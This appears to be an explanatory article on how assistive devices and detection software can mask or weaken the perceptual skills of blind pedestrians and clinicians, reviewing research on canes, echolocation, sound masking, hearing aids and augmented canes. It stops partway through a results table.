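# How AI assistance can weaken the perceptual skills its users rely on

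## The perceptual skills people use before a machine helps

A blind pedestrian crossing a street has to find the edge of the road, work out how the traffic is moving, choose when to step off and walk in a straight line to the far kerb. Many people do this with a white cane, their hearing and their memory of the route. They are using skilled perception, a practised ability to pick out and interpret what one sees, hears or feels in order to act. Doctors use similar skills to find small growths in the bowel or faint shadows on an X-ray, as do pilots and people who find their own way around a city. Automated assistants can now help with each of these tasks by warning of obstacles, describing scenes, marking suspicious places in an image or giving directions. This help can prevent injuries and reveal disease that a person would have missed, but it can also disturb a skill while the person is using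 it or leave it weaker afterwards. Whether it harms a skill depends a good deal on what the skill consists of and which cues it needs.

### Crossing a street without sight

*How people who are blind or visually impaired cross streets*, part of a US guide to accessible pedestrian signals, breaks the crossing into a series of questions. One is whether the traveller has reached a street. The signs are the kerb or the slope of a ramp underfoot, the point where the building line ends and the sound opens out, cars running on the street alongside, and cars stopping on the street ahead. These are natural cues, meaning information available from the surroundings without any device. At a crossing with traffic lights, pedestrians usually wait for a surge of cars on the parallel street, which suggests that the light in that direction has turned green, and start walking with it. The same cars then help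 them walk in a straight line. Without that traffic, people are more likely to veer towards the junction or away from it.

The surge is a weaker cue than it used to be. *Teaching Blind Pedestrians to Cross at Complex Signalized Intersections* gives two reasons. The first burst of noise no longer reliably marks the start of the walk signal where drivers may legally turn right on red. Lights that adjust to traffic also have no fixed pattern to learn by listening, and the pedestrian may have to press a button and cross in the very next phase, with few or no parallel cars to line up with.

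Knowing which street you are on also takes memory, and travellers often count blocks and crossings. The National Academies' *Perceptual, Cognitive, and Environmental Factors*, a review chapter from the 1980s, distinguishes what a traveller perceives on the spot from what they remember. A person without sight perceives less of a space from any one position, so they must rely more on memory and inference. A bump in the pavement over a tree root can be a landmark, because someone who has walked the route several times knows exactly where they are when they reach it. A clue is less certain; for example, the sound of splashing water suggests a puddle in the road ahead. A traveller crossing an open hotel lobby to a corridor on the other side can deliberately aim well to the right of it, so that they know to turn left at the far wall. If they aimed straight at the corridor and missed, they would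 not know which way to turn.

Blokland, van Loef and colleagues (2025), in *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision*, asked eleven visually impaired people in the Netherlands to describe a route they knew well. Hearing came up 214 times, remaining vision 102 times and touch 95 times, but the interviews were designed around hearing and touch, so the counts are only a rough guide to what matters most. One person knew that the stairs to their home were near when a neighbour's parrot whistled. Another recognised a corner by feeling the street's slight slope in their legs. When in doubt, most people checked their main cue against a second one rather than blending several senses into one picture of an object, and some kept a spare cue in case the first disappeared. A device that drowns out one sound may therefore also remove the traveller's check on another cue. People also differ a lot. One woman with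 12 to 15 per cent of normal vision hardly mentioned hearing or touch, and when she did, they seemed to be more of a distraction to her.

### The white cane and what it misses

Hoover developed the standard cane technique in 1944. Berthe, Bogaert and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Point Laser Detection Device for Ground Hazards in Blind Mobility*, describe how the user keeps the hand in front of the middle of the body and swings the tip from the wrist, in time with the feet, in an arc about as wide as the shoulders. As the left foot goes forward, the tip goes right and checks the ground where the right foot will land next. The British charity Guide Dogs, in *touch technique with your long cane*, advises an arc that reaches three or four inches past the body on each side.

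In "two-point touch", the cane's tip taps the ground at each end of the arc and rises no more than two or three inches in between. In "constant contact", the tip stays on the ground. The Washington State School for the Blind's *White Cane Technique* (2021) recommends constant contact for noticing a change of surface, such as from cement to brick, and for warning of a drop-off. The guide adds a third technique for finding a path that branches off the pavement, in which the cane follows a wall, a fence or the edge of the footpath. People whom Blokland and colleagues interviewed used the end of the edge to judge where to turn. They also listened to the cane, because a staircase can sound hollow under the tip and a wall sounds different from an open space.

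The cane gives very little warning, however. For a person 1.70 metres tall with a 1.30-metre cane at 45 degrees, Berthe and colleagues calculate that the tip is about 90 centimetres in front of the feet. At a walking speed of one metre per second, that leaves 0.9 seconds to notice a step and stop. Their simulation also shows gaps between sweeps. Even with perfect technique, the cane can miss a post 15 centimetres high and 13 centimetres wide in the path of a foot. Technique is seldom perfect, and they cite studies of visually impaired travellers and blindfolded mobility instructors in which both groups often placed their feet on ground the cane had not checked. Berthe and colleagues had good reason to look for these gaps because they were building a device to fill them, but the geometry is easy to verify.

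The cane's more obvious gap is at head height, because it sweeps the pavement and passes underneath branches and low signs. In late 2009, Manduchi and Kurniawan surveyed 307 people for *Watch Your Head, Mind Your Step*, all of them blind or legally blind (some had useful sight left, but below the legal threshold). Thirteen per cent had head-level accidents at least once a month, mostly outdoors, where tree branches were the main cause. Nearly a quarter of the accidents had medical consequences, such as stitches or broken teeth. People with guide dogs fared no better than people with canes. Nearly all the respondents travelled independently and many had years of experience, so lack of practice does not seem to be the main explanation.

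Engineers have tried to fill such gaps with electronic travel aids, which sense the surroundings and report them to a blind or low-vision traveller by sound, speech or vibration. An augmented white cane, for example, has sensors on the cane itself and warns of obstacles beyond its tip. The plain cane is still widely used, however. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 108 studies, attributes this partly to the cane's simplicity and partly to the way it leaves the ears free for traffic and echoes.

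### Hearing obstacles and open doorways

Echolocation is the perception of objects and spaces from reflected sound, often from one's own tongue clicks. Scientists once called it "facial vision" and did not know whether it worked through pressure on the skin or through hearing. Thaler recounts in *Using Sound to Get Around* that experiments in the 1940s showed that people were hearing the echoes. Mouth clicks are well suited to echolocation because they are short and very repeatable, and because the mouth is always the same distance from the ears, so the listener can attribute changes in the returning sound to the surroundings. Practised listeners become very precise. In *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019) tested eight blind people who had used clicks daily for more than three years. The participants could detect a 3-centimetre shift in an object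 half a metre away, and a 7-centimetre shift at a metre and a half.

Good blind travellers can often tell by ear, without clicking, whether a door along a corridor is open. Simon, Gilden and colleagues (2012), in *Acoustic Cues Used by Blind Travelers*, put tiny microphones in the ear canals of eight blind people and recorded the sound as they walked through an office building. An open doorway and a solid surface differed in loudness by at most 5.5 decibels, mainly below 1,500 hertz. The relation between the sounds at the two ears changed much more. Beside a closed door, reflections made the two sounds similar over a wide range of time delays, while beside an open door the match was weaker and fell within a narrower range. Simon and colleagues suggest that blind pedestrians use this difference, though the recordings show only that it was available to them.

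They count such reflected background noise as echolocation. In four experiments, Ashmead and colleagues found that visually impaired children follow walls by listening to the build-up of low-frequency sound beside them. Ashmead's team prefers not to call this echolocation, because the children were not making the sound themselves. Cues this faint are easy to mask, which means that another sound can make them harder to detect, identify or locate. A spoken message might well mask the sound cues from an open doorway at a volume that would leave a passing lorry clearly audible.

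*The Flexible Action System* (Thaler, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on which obstacles the cane and echolocation each help people avoid. Seven blind echolocation experts, ten blind beginners and fourteen blindfolded sighted beginners walked towards an 80-centimetre polystyrene square that either hung at head height or stood on the floor. The table gives the share of trials that ended in a collision, averaged over all three groups.

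| Technique | Obstacle at head height | Obstacle on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Cane only | 88% | 1% |
| Echolocation only | 36% | 68% |
| Cane and echolocation | 37% | 1% |

The room was quiet and the obstacle was large and flat, so these figures probably overstate how well echolocation protects people from tree branches. On the other hand, most participants were beginners with an hour's training. The experts walked as fast as sighted people using their vision, while the blind beginners walked no faster than the blindfolded beginners.

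That last result suggests that the skill comes from practice, not from blindness alone. But Kolarik, Scarfe and colleagues (2017), in *Blindness enhances auditory obstacle circumvention*, found that eight blind people with no earlier training in echolocation used sound to get around an obstacle more smoothly and with fewer collisions than blindfolded sighted people. All eight had lost their sight by the age of five and most were in their forties or fifties, so they had spent decades listening to rooms. Both groups were small, and the question remains open.

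### Visual search in medicine

An endoscopist searches by sight, but what they see depends on where they steer the camera, much as what a cane user detects depends on where they sweep the cane. In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and does most of the searching while slowly drawing it back. They are looking for polyps, growths some of which can turn into cancer. A polyp may be a few millimetres across, flat, similar in colour to the lining around it, or hidden behind a fold. So the endoscopist washes away residue, inflates the bowel, angles the tip to see behind the folds and rechecks places that looked odd.

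A radiologist reading a mammogram searches a fixed image by moving only their gaze. The skill includes knowing where to look and comparing the image with the other breast or with last year's image. A reader can miss a tumour by never looking at it, or by looking directly at it and mistaking it for normal tissue. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious places in an image for a human reader. A mark may help with either kind of miss, but only where the software has found something, so the patient still depends on the reader's own search everywhere else.

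### Interference, deskilling and skills never learned

Suppose a blind traveller wears an earpiece that announces shops. An announcement masks the surge of parallel traffic, and the traveller misses the start of the crossing phase. With the earpiece out, the traveller hears the next surge as well as ever. This is interference, a disturbance of the skill while the assistant is on. It can happen without masking, because a person who is busy with a message can fail to notice a sound that reaches the ear clearly. Or the traveller may hear a car, get a message that the road is clear, and believe the message. This is automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants when it conflicts with one's own evidence.

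Deskilling is the decline of a skill a person already had, after a machine takes over its practice. An endoscopist who has worked for months with software that draws boxes around polyps might search less thoroughly when the software is off. A withdrawal test can detect such a decline by measuring unaided performance, which is how well the person does the task with the assistant off. It takes this measurement after a period of assisted work and compares it with the level before that period. Good results with the assistant on do not rule out a decline, since the software may be making up for it.

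A trainee who has only ever searched with the boxes has no earlier skill to lose, so doing badly without them is not a decline. Evidence that the software held back learning has to come from a comparison with trainees who learned without it. Blind travellers do much of their learning in orientation and mobility training, where professionals teach them how to know where they are and travel safely with little or no sight. Not everybody has had it; two of the eleven people Blokland and colleagues interviewed had not used it to learn routes.

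Quieter or better-timed messages may fix interference, but they will not restore a skill that has weakened from lack of practice. Unaided performance can also fall for reasons unrelated to the machine, such as the traveller's hearing getting worse or the city changing the signals at a familiar junction. Researchers who run a withdrawal test without a comparison group will struggle to tell these causes from deskilling.

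Handing over perceptual work is not always harmful. Walking with a guide dog lets a person pay less attention to some of their surroundings. The dog users Blokland and colleagues interviewed saw this as an advantage, while cane users without dogs saw it as a drawback.

### What to compare an assistant with

For someone who already has a technique, a fair test of an assistant compares it with the same person using that technique. Having blindfolded sighted volunteers cross a room with the device and then with nothing can easily make it look good, but few real users start from nothing. In the trials by Thaler and colleagues, people using only a cane hit the floor obstacle in 1 per cent of trials and the head-height obstacle in 88 per cent. An alarm for objects of that size on the ground could therefore hardly improve on the cane, and it might take up attention, while an alarm for head-height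 obstacles could help much more.

Manduchi and Kurniawan cite an estimate that only about 42 per cent of blind people in the United States used a cane in 1990. Others rely on a dog, a companion or what sight they have, and many avoid unfamiliar places, as the National Academies chapter acknowledges. If an assistant lets such a person make a trip they would otherwise not attempt, the right comparison may be with staying at home, and the assistant can be well worth having even if it does some harm to a skill. The balance of benefit and harm is different for a confident traveller, who would make the trip anyway. Zandi and colleagues find that much of the research assumes an assistive system should replace the traveller's perceptual work rather than take part in it, and they point to evidence against this assumption from blind people walking with guide dogs and robot dogs.

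Users also compare the device with the cane and their own hearing, and some stop using it. Researchers call this decision abandonment, whether or not the need for which the user got the device remains. The term covers people whose device broke down as well as those who found that the cane and their own ears worked better.

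## Device sounds that hide sounds the user needs

A talking device's voice can cover the sound of traffic, which is one reason to leave the device at home. Walker and Lindsay (2005), in *Navigation Performance in a Virtual Environment with Bonephones*, noted that many potential users of audio navigation, especially people with visual impairments, hesitate to adopt it if they must wear headphones that dull the sounds around them. Designs that leave the ears open avoid blocking outside sound, but the device's own audio can still mask what the traveller is listening for.

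### How one sound hides another

Different places along the inner ear respond to different frequencies. A sound becomes hard to hear when another sound causes much stronger activity at the same places, so a high-pitched beep hides another high-pitched beep far better than it hides the rumble of a lorry. The frequencies don't have to match exactly, and low sounds hide higher ones more easily than the reverse. Much of the energy in speech lies at the same low frequencies as the faint cue from an open doorway, so a voice in the ear can make that cue harder to hear.

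Speech has gaps in which a listener can catch pieces of the sound of an approaching car, whereas a steady hum has none. A loud sound also hides fainter ones for a fraction of a second after it stops, and it can disturb a listener's sense of direction for longer. Kopčo, Best and Shinn-Cunningham (2007), in *Sound localization with a preceding distractor*, played people a click from a known place and then, 25 to 400 milliseconds later, a second click to locate. The first click biased their judgments of where the second came from and made them more variable. An alert that ends just before a car horn sounds might do the same, though the experiment tested clicks in a laboratory, not sounds on a street.

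The usual measure of how well a sound stands out is the signal-to-noise ratio. In decibels, it is the level of the wanted sound minus the level of everything that competes with it. The decibel scale is logarithmic, and 10 decibels more means ten times the power. To combine two unrelated sounds, one therefore has to convert their levels to power, add, and convert back:

total level = 10 × log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10))

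Suppose a car reaches a traveller's ear at 50 decibels, on a street where all the other noise comes to 45. The signal-to-noise ratio is +5 decibels. Then an assistant speaks at 55 decibels. In units of power, the street noise is about 31,600 and the voice about 316,200, which add up to 347,800, or 55.4 decibels. The car is as loud as before, but its signal-to-noise ratio has dropped to −5.4 decibels. The table repeats the calculation for other volumes.

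| Level of the voice | Voice and street noise together | Signal-to-noise ratio of the car |
|---|---|---|
| No voice | 45.0 dB | +5.0 dB |
| 35 dB | 45.4 dB | +4.6 dB |
| 45 dB | 48.0 dB | +2.0 dB |
| 55 dB | 55.4 dB | −5.4 dB |
| 65 dB | 65.0 dB | −15.0 dB |

At 35 decibels the voice hides almost none of the sounds the traveller needs, but few people could follow it because it is 10 decibels below the street noise. To understand a message, the user has to turn the voice up in noisy places, where cars are already hard to hear. *Effect of Environmental Noise, Distance and Warning Sound on Pedestrians' Auditory Detectability* cites background levels of about 55 decibels in a park and 64 in a crowded shopping street.

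A single signal-to-noise ratio doesn't account for people having two ears. Sound from a car on the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier than the right, and is slightly louder there. The brain uses these differences to locate a sound and to separate it from others. A listener can usually detect a sound at a lower signal-to-noise ratio when the masking sound comes from a different direction, an advantage called spatial release from masking. A voice played equally into both ears seems to be in the middle of the head, so a car on the left should be easier to separate from it than a car straight ahead.

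### What noise costs at the kerb

At a crossing without a signal or stop sign, a blind pedestrian commonly waits for quiet. Sauerburger (2012) explains in *Crossing Where There Is No Traffic Control* that this is safe only if the time between hearing a car and its arrival is at least as long as the time it takes to cross. Sauerburger, who teaches mobility, and her colleague Wall Emerson measured these warning times with blind listeners on real streets. *What is "Quiet"?*, a page of her guide for instructors, reports some of the results. On a straight, flat street with background noise of 37 decibels or less, the listeners heard every vehicle more than eight seconds before it arrived. At 49 decibels the average warning time was less than eight seconds, and at 55 no warning time was more than eight.

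A traveller who needs eight seconds to cross would normally hear the average car in time. If a continuous voice acted like street noise of the same level, the 55-decibel announcement in the example would keep that traveller from hearing any car in time. This estimate probably overstates the harm, because a voice pauses and its frequencies only partly match those of tyres and engines. The signal-to-noise ratio is also an imperfect guide to warning time. To her surprise, Sauerburger found no relation between how loud a vehicle was and how early people heard it, but background noise, hills and bends made a large difference.

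Based on the same figures, a badly timed announcement seems likely to do the most harm on a calm residential street, where a pedestrian could otherwise rely on listening. In a city, the daytime background is often above 55 decibels even when nothing seems to be happening, so a pedestrian may be unable to rely on quiet even without a device.

Traffic also masks other traffic. *Auditory distance perception in humans* reviews research in which blind listeners had to wait several seconds for the sound of a passing car to fade before they could judge the next one. A device message that begins in those seconds uses up part of the gap in which they might have crossed. A car that stops to let someone cross can also mask the sound of a vehicle in the next lane. Sauerburger describes a night in Wheaton, Maryland, when a car stopped for a blind man, his visually impaired wife and his guide dog. Another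 driver pulled around it and killed all three. We can't know what the couple would have heard without the waiting car's engine, but a device message at that moment would have made listening harder.

### Taking hearing away in a maze

People who still have some sight also depend on sound when they walk. In *Quantifying the impact on navigation performance in visually impaired*, Kreilinger, Georgi and colleagues (2018) tested ten people with severely limited vision in a 7 by 2.8 metre maze containing boxes of different heights and a step. Each person walked it six times with normal hearing, six with ear plugs under earmuffs, and six with normal hearing and a hand-held ultrasonic aid that vibrated more strongly as an obstacle came closer. They had practised with the aid at home for a week. The researchers rearranged the maze between runs and asked everyone to give equal weight to speed and avoiding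 contact.

With normal hearing, a run through the maze took 65.6 seconds on average and included 9.1 contacts with walls or obstacles. Blocking the ears added 11.4 seconds (17.4 per cent) and three contacts. People also spent more of the run facing well away from their direction of travel, which Kreilinger and colleagues took as a sign of disorientation. The room was quiet and the rules forbade mouth clicks, so the walkers must have been getting useful information from the sounds of footsteps, brushes against obstacles and the little noise from outside.

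The vibrating aid cut contacts by 4.7, roughly half, and left the average time almost unchanged. Five people got faster with the aid and five got slower. Kreilinger and colleagues describe those who got faster as daring and those who got slower as cautious. The aid did not significantly reduce the time people spent disoriented. It could reveal a box within two and a half metres but not the layout of the maze.

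The 17.4 per cent figure measures the effect of ear plugs and muffs, which simulate hearing loss, and is not an estimate of the effect of a talking assistant. Plugs and muffs weaken every sound for the whole walk, whereas an assistant adds a sound, usually for a few seconds, that may carry useful information. That sound may also take up attention in a way that plugs do not. The experiment shows that these walkers used their hearing, and how much they lost without it. The result for the aid does not show how it compares with a white cane, because nobody in the maze carried one.

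### Echoes in noise

Echoes are fainter than most of the sounds a traveller uses, but people can still use them to locate an object while a louder sound is playing. Thaler, Castillo-Serrano and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Effects of type of emission and masking sound, and their spatial correspondence*. They put microphones in the ears of a dummy head and recorded clicks reflecting off a 50-centimetre disc one metre away, 20 degrees to the left or right. Volunteers then heard two of these recordings through earphones, each against a masking sound that was the same in both ears, and said which one had the disc on the left. A computer adjusted the levels to find the signal-to-noise ratio at which a person was right three times out of four. That ratio was about −15 decibels against steady noise and −43 against a rapid train of other clicks, which means people could do the task with a much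 stronger masker when it consisted of clicks.

In a second task, people picked the clearer of two echoes in recordings that were identical in both ears. Against other clicks, the ratio they needed rose by 42 decibels, to about zero. Against steady noise, it rose by less than four, which could be chance. Separating sounds by direction therefore seems to help a great deal when the masker is a series of clicks, such as other people's cane taps, and very little when it is continuous, like rain or traffic. Some of the 42-decibel rise may come from the change of task, from locating an echo to judging its clarity. The decibel values also do not apply directly to a street, because they compare the masker with the outgoing click, not the echo. Thaler and colleagues did not test speech, which differs from both maskers.

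Researchers compared blind people who had echolocated every day for years with blind and sighted beginners. All three groups showed the same pattern, and the experts' ratios were not significantly better. If this holds up, an assistant's designer cannot assume that skilled echolocators will hear the echoes they need despite the announcements. But each task had only three experts, too few to rule out a useful advantage, and every beginner had to reach 90 per cent accuracy in quiet before the noise began. That training may have removed much of the gap between beginners and experts.

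Outside the laboratory, echolocators can click louder in noise, and earlier work by the same group found that this compensates for it. Pedestrians can't make an approaching car louder. Daniel Kish, who co-authored the masking experiments, suggests in *Teaching to determine crossable gaps* that students occasionally turn their heads, or step forward or back, to pick out faint traffic. Turning the head changes how street sounds reach each ear but not how a voice from headphones does, which might help the listener tell them apart.

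### Headphones that leave the ears open

Bone-conduction headphones rest on the head, usually just in front of the ears, and send vibrations through the skull to the inner ear, leaving the ear canals open. Manufacturers have marketed them to joggers and cyclists as safer, and they are an obvious choice for blind travellers too. They carry a device's sounds well enough. Walker and Lindsay found that people could use them to find their way through a virtual environment, and *Effects of Bone Vibrator Position on Auditory Spatial Perception Tasks* (2015) concluded that listeners locate artificial three-dimensional sounds about as well through bone conduction as through ordinary headphones.

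Pedestrians also need to hear traffic while they follow the device. In an experiment that Bordeau et al. (2025) describe as encouraging, blind people used bone-conduction headphones to identify colours and shapes from coded sounds, and managed to ignore irrelevant background noise. On a pavement, some of that noise is traffic, so a person who has learned to tune it out may do very well on the device's test but worse at crossing a road.

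An experiment published in 2017 tested how well people wearing headphones can locate sounds around them. Listeners sat in a ring of loudspeakers and pointed toward each sound while the headphones were either silent or playing a story, which they were asked to follow or ignore. Their errors in direction were larger when the story was playing, and larger still when it had background music. The errors grew most for sounds confined to a narrow band of frequencies. Listeners did no worse when following the story than when ignoring it, which suggests that the story masked the other sounds more than it drew attention away from them. If so, telling users to concentrate on the street will not fix the problem.

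Listeners also tended to place outside sounds too close to where the headphone sound seemed to come from. They could still hear the outside sounds easily, so a walker might not notice the error. For someone who uses the sound of parallel traffic to walk straight, a small, consistent error to one side may be worse than an occasional large one, because it can cause them to veer. However, the listeners were in a ring of loudspeakers rather than crossing a road, so the experiment does not show how far a pedestrian would drift.

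Open-ear listening does better in other experiments, largely because they compare it with other ways of listening. May (2018), in *Modifying distracting headphone audio to increase situation awareness*, played people music over an audio-only simulation of a road and asked them where the vehicles were and where they would be next. People did better with bone conduction than with ordinary headphones, and better listening with one ear than with two. May and Walker (2020), in *Preserving auditory situation awareness in headphone-distracted persons*, likewise found that each of these measures helped people locate vehicles in some conditions. So bone conduction can be safer than playing the same music through headphones that cover the ears, but still less safe than no music. The first comparison is useful for choosing headphones, and the second for deciding whether a message should play during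 a crossing.

May also tried processing the music so that it seemed to come from outside the head. This helped people locate hazards under some conditions but made them worse at noticing them. A designer who moves a voice to one side to separate it from traffic may therefore help users locate hazards but cause them to miss more. Bone conduction also limits this method, because a vibrator on one side of the skull reaches both inner ears and blurs the difference between the sounds they receive.

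The volume and content of the device's sound also matter. Patrick, Jeon and Dam (2024), in *Acoustic Situation Awareness and Its Effects on Pedestrian Safety*, had 35 people cross a virtual campus street 48 times each while listening for an ambulance siren. They noticed the siren sooner when the music was quiet, and when bone-conduction headphones played music without lyrics. A bus idling beside the crossing slowed them down. Unlike blind travellers, the participants could see the street, and a siren is designed to be heard.

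The advice to wear an earbud in only one ear suits a sighted cyclist better than a blind pedestrian. Either can still hear a car with the open ear, but the earbud disturbs the comparison between the two ears, which Simon and colleagues suggest reveals an open doorway.

### Hearing aids and the direction of sound

A hearing aid's automatic processing can also disturb the natural cues that tell a user where a sound is coming from, as Reed, Nemargut and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact of Hearing Impairment on Independent Travel*. The device changes the shape of the outer ear, which normally gives a sound a different tone depending on whether it comes from in front or behind. Processing delays can upset the difference in arrival time between the ears. Most aids also compress sound, amplifying quiet sounds more than loud ones. Suppose a car on the left reaches the left ear at 70 decibels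 and the right at 60. Two aids that work independently and halve differences in level will deliver those sounds only 5 decibels apart, so the car will seem closer to straight ahead than it is.

Many hearing aids have directional microphones, which favour sounds from the front and turn down those from the sides and rear. This helps in a conversation, but at a junction it can turn down the traffic beside a blind person, which they use to line themselves up. *Head movement and its relation to hearing*, a review, reports that people wearing directional microphones take longer to turn towards a new sound far to one side and make more searching movements on the way. Some hearing-aid users also have trouble judging distance. *Effect of hearing aids on the externalization of everyday sounds* mentions interviews in which users said that some sounds, including passing trucks, could seem to be inside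 their own heads.

Reed and colleagues surveyed 161 people with different combinations of vision and hearing. Of the blind people who wore hearing aids, 75 per cent said the aids always helped them understand speech, but only 25 per cent said the aids always helped them locate sounds. Sighted users showed a similar drop, though they can also locate a car by looking. One blind participant, whose spouse was also blind, said that "everything talks at home" and that it was sometimes impossible to tell where a sound was coming from. In that household, several talking devices masked one another.

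In *Perceived sound localization abilities in blind individuals* (2026), a later survey by an overlapping team, Agrawal, Cihunka and colleagues asked 58 blind adults how hard they found 35 everyday tasks, such as working out by ear where a car or a person was. Thirty of them were hard of hearing, and 21 of those wore hearing aids. The survey attracted attention for finding no significant association between wearing aids and how well people thought they could locate sounds. A Johns Hopkins Medicine press release about the survey, *Adults with concurrent hearing and vision loss report barriers and challenges* (2026), discusses patients' confidence, but the questionnaire measured reported difficulty.

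The finding is weak evidence that hearing aids do not help. Only nine hard-of-hearing people did not use them, and because the survey did not measure anyone's hearing, those nine may have had milder losses than the people who did. Comparing the same people before and after they got hearing aids would provide much stronger evidence. Agrawal and colleagues ask mobility instructors and audiologists to work together to choose and fit aids that preserve spatial hearing, which would make little sense if aids were useless for it.

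In *Experiences of people with dual sensory loss in various areas of life*, people with both hearing and vision loss said that hearing aids or cochlear implants helped them detect traffic, which they then located with their remaining sight. A totally blind person can't locate traffic this way, so an aid that clearly helps one traveller can have both benefits and drawbacks for another. Some of the blind people Reed and colleagues surveyed wore their aids for certain tasks and took them out for others, and several had persuaded an audiologist to adjust the settings for particular places.

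Hearing loss often makes it harder for the ear to separate frequencies, so an assistant's voice at a given loudness hides more of the other sounds. Users with hearing loss may also have less skill to fall back on. NZ Optics' *Hearing loss impairs visual rehab* reports on a study of 611 adults in low-vision rehabilitation at 28 US centres, in which the 253 with hearing impairment tended to gain less. Eyes On Eyecare's *Low vision rehab less effective in patients with hearing loss* (2026) adds that the association held whether or not they used hearing aids. An assistant tested only on people with good hearing could easily look safer than it is for many of its likely buyers.

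### Vibration and speech on request

A gentle vibration against the skin adds almost no sound at the ear, so it can warn a user of a branch without masking the sound of a car. The maze results show that such a warning can prevent collisions. Vibration can also replace sounds a person cannot hear. In *Monitor, a Vibrotactile Aid for Environmental Perception*, four people with severe hearing and vision loss tried a vibrating aid in traffic. Without it, they noticed people and vehicles coming from behind only after these had passed. With it, three of the four detected every event in the test and the fourth detected 57 per cent. Identifying the events was harder, and the results varied considerably between people.

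Vibration can also mask what the user needs to feel. A cane user feels the pavement through the handle, and a motor buzzing there might hide the change from cement to brick. Putting the motor on the other wrist or on a belt would avoid that. Vibration also carries little detail. It can become stronger as the user nears a wall, but it cannot give the name of a shop or the number of a bus. The user also needs time to interpret the pattern.

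Few sounds convey names and numbers as well as speech, and the simplest way to keep speech from covering traffic is to let the user decide when to hear it. A traveller can ask which shop they are passing while standing by the building line, then walk to the kerb with the device silent. This only works if the answer is short or the user can cut it off at once, because a car may arrive in the middle of a long description. The description may also be wrong, whenever the user chooses to hear it.

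A device that speaks only when asked cannot warn travellers about dangers they do not suspect, such as a low branch ahead. This is a reason to use brief vibrations for the few hazards that the cane and the ears miss, and speech for answering the traveller's questions. The device should then speak unasked only when there is a strong reason. The name of a shop, for example, is not urgent enough to interrupt someone listening for cars at a kerb.

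## The cost of extra obstacle alerts

A gentle vibration hides almost no traffic noise, but the user still has to notice it, work out what it refers to and decide whether to react. This work seems to slow down people using augmented white canes, even though a cane that warns of obstacles sooner ought to let them walk faster.

### Why an earlier warning should help

People can walk safely only at speeds that let them stop within the ground they have checked. If a traveller needs one second to notice an obstacle and stop, a cane tip 90 centimetres in front of their feet lets them walk at up to 0.9 metres per second. A sensor that reaches 2 metres ahead would raise the limit to 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk.

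*The Cost of Knowing* (Skovfoged, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2022) cites walking speeds that fit this reasoning. On routes without obstacles, blind people walked at about 0.9 metres per second with a cane, 1.45 with a guide dog and 1.8 with a sighted guide. Dogs and guides see much further than a cane reaches, but they also choose the path, which an obstacle alarm does not, so the longer view cannot explain the whole difference.

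By the same arithmetic, extra range seems to stop being useful at low walking speeds. Someone walking between obstacles at 0.5 metres per second has 1.8 seconds to react to whatever the cane touches, so stopping distance no longer limits their speed. An earlier warning might still help them plan a way round, but on a crowded course they have little speed to gain and many obstacles can set off an alert.

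### Slower walking in almost every test

Skovfoged and colleagues collected earlier tests that compared an augmented cane with an ordinary one. Each pair of figures in the table lists the ordinary cane first and the augmented cane second.

| People tested | Sensor range | Obstacles per metre | Collisions | Speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 blindfolded | 1 m | 0.25 | about equal | about equal |
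| 15 blindfolded | 2 m | 0.33 | fewer with augmented cane | 0.33 / 0.19 |
| 31 blindfolded | 1.5 m | 0.24 | 2.2 / 1.9 | 0.26 / 0.21 |
| 10 visually impaired | 1.5 m | 0.24 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.40 / 0.33 |
| 20 visually impaired | 2 m | 0.70 | 8 / 6.5 | 0.31 / 0.30 |
| 8 visually impaired | 2 m | 0.48 | 7.8 / 4.2 | 0.62 / 0.49 |
| 28 visually impaired | 3 m | 0.82 | 5.6 / 0.4 | slower with augmented cane |

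Even in the test with no clear difference in speed, 12 of the 16 people walked more slowly with the device. The clear reductions in collisions came from courses with obstacles too high to find with a cane. Bumping into things takes time, so people who had fewer collisions should have finished sooner, but they did not.

The rows for 31 blindfolded and 10 visually impaired people come from a Brazilian experiment published in 2020. The visually impaired participants used a white cane every day, while the blindfolded ones had never used one. They walked a 21-metre outdoor path with five obstacles on the ground and two hanging ones. The electronic cane had an ultrasonic sensor for obstacles above the waist, and its signal grew stronger as the user approached one. Everyone had about five minutes to get used to it. Both groups walked nearly a fifth more slowly when they switched to the electronic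 cane.

The electronic cane did not help people detect obstacles on the ground. They detected 68 per cent with the ordinary cane and 65 per cent with the electronic one, a difference that could be chance. The sensor itself picked up only 27 per cent, so most detections still came from the cane tip. Among the visually impaired participants, detection on the ground fell from 72 to 60 per cent with the electronic cane, but with only ten people, that could also be chance.

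With the electronic cane, the blindfolded group detected 79 per cent of the hanging obstacles, which is the study's headline figure. The visually impaired group detected 65 per cent, and the average for everyone was about 76 per cent. The ordinary cane could not find any of these obstacles.

A difference in obstacles complicates the speed comparison for the visually impaired participants. The researchers removed the hanging obstacles when this group used the ordinary cane, so that they wouldn't walk into them. Their walk with the electronic cane therefore had two more obstacles to avoid, and it always came second. The blindfolded group faced the hanging obstacles with both canes and slowed by about the same proportion, so the extra obstacles are unlikely to fully explain the slowdown.

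### Four explanations for the slowdown

Earlier researchers had suggested that users might slow down because they have more alerts to process, because many alerts concern things that are not in their way, because they choose to when they know an obstacle is coming, or because vibration patterns are hard to decode. Skovfoged and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between these four explanations.

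Their course was 7 metres long and 2.8 metres wide, with six cardboard boxes on the floor and a thin wooden strip down the middle to follow. Virtual reality trackers on the walker's shoulder and cane gave a computer their exact positions. The computer already had the boxes' positions, so it could simulate a sensor that never made a mistake. False alarms therefore could not have caused any slowdown.

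The simulated sensor had two views. In the "conical" view, the cane vibrated for the nearest box it was pointing at. In the "tunnel" view, it vibrated only if that box was also in the straight path ahead of the walker's body. Each view had a range of either two or four metres. A motor under the index finger vibrated for a box one to two metres away, and with the longer range, motors under the middle and ring fingers signalled boxes at two greater distances. Walkers relied on the cane itself to detect boxes less than a metre away.

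Ten sighted students took the test blindfolded, followed by six visually impaired people who used a cane as their main aid. Five of the six were totally blind or could sense only light. The table gives averages per walk, with both ranges combined.

| Group and cane | Speed (m/s) | Collisions | Boxes touched with cane | Boxes signalled by vibration | Total vibrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
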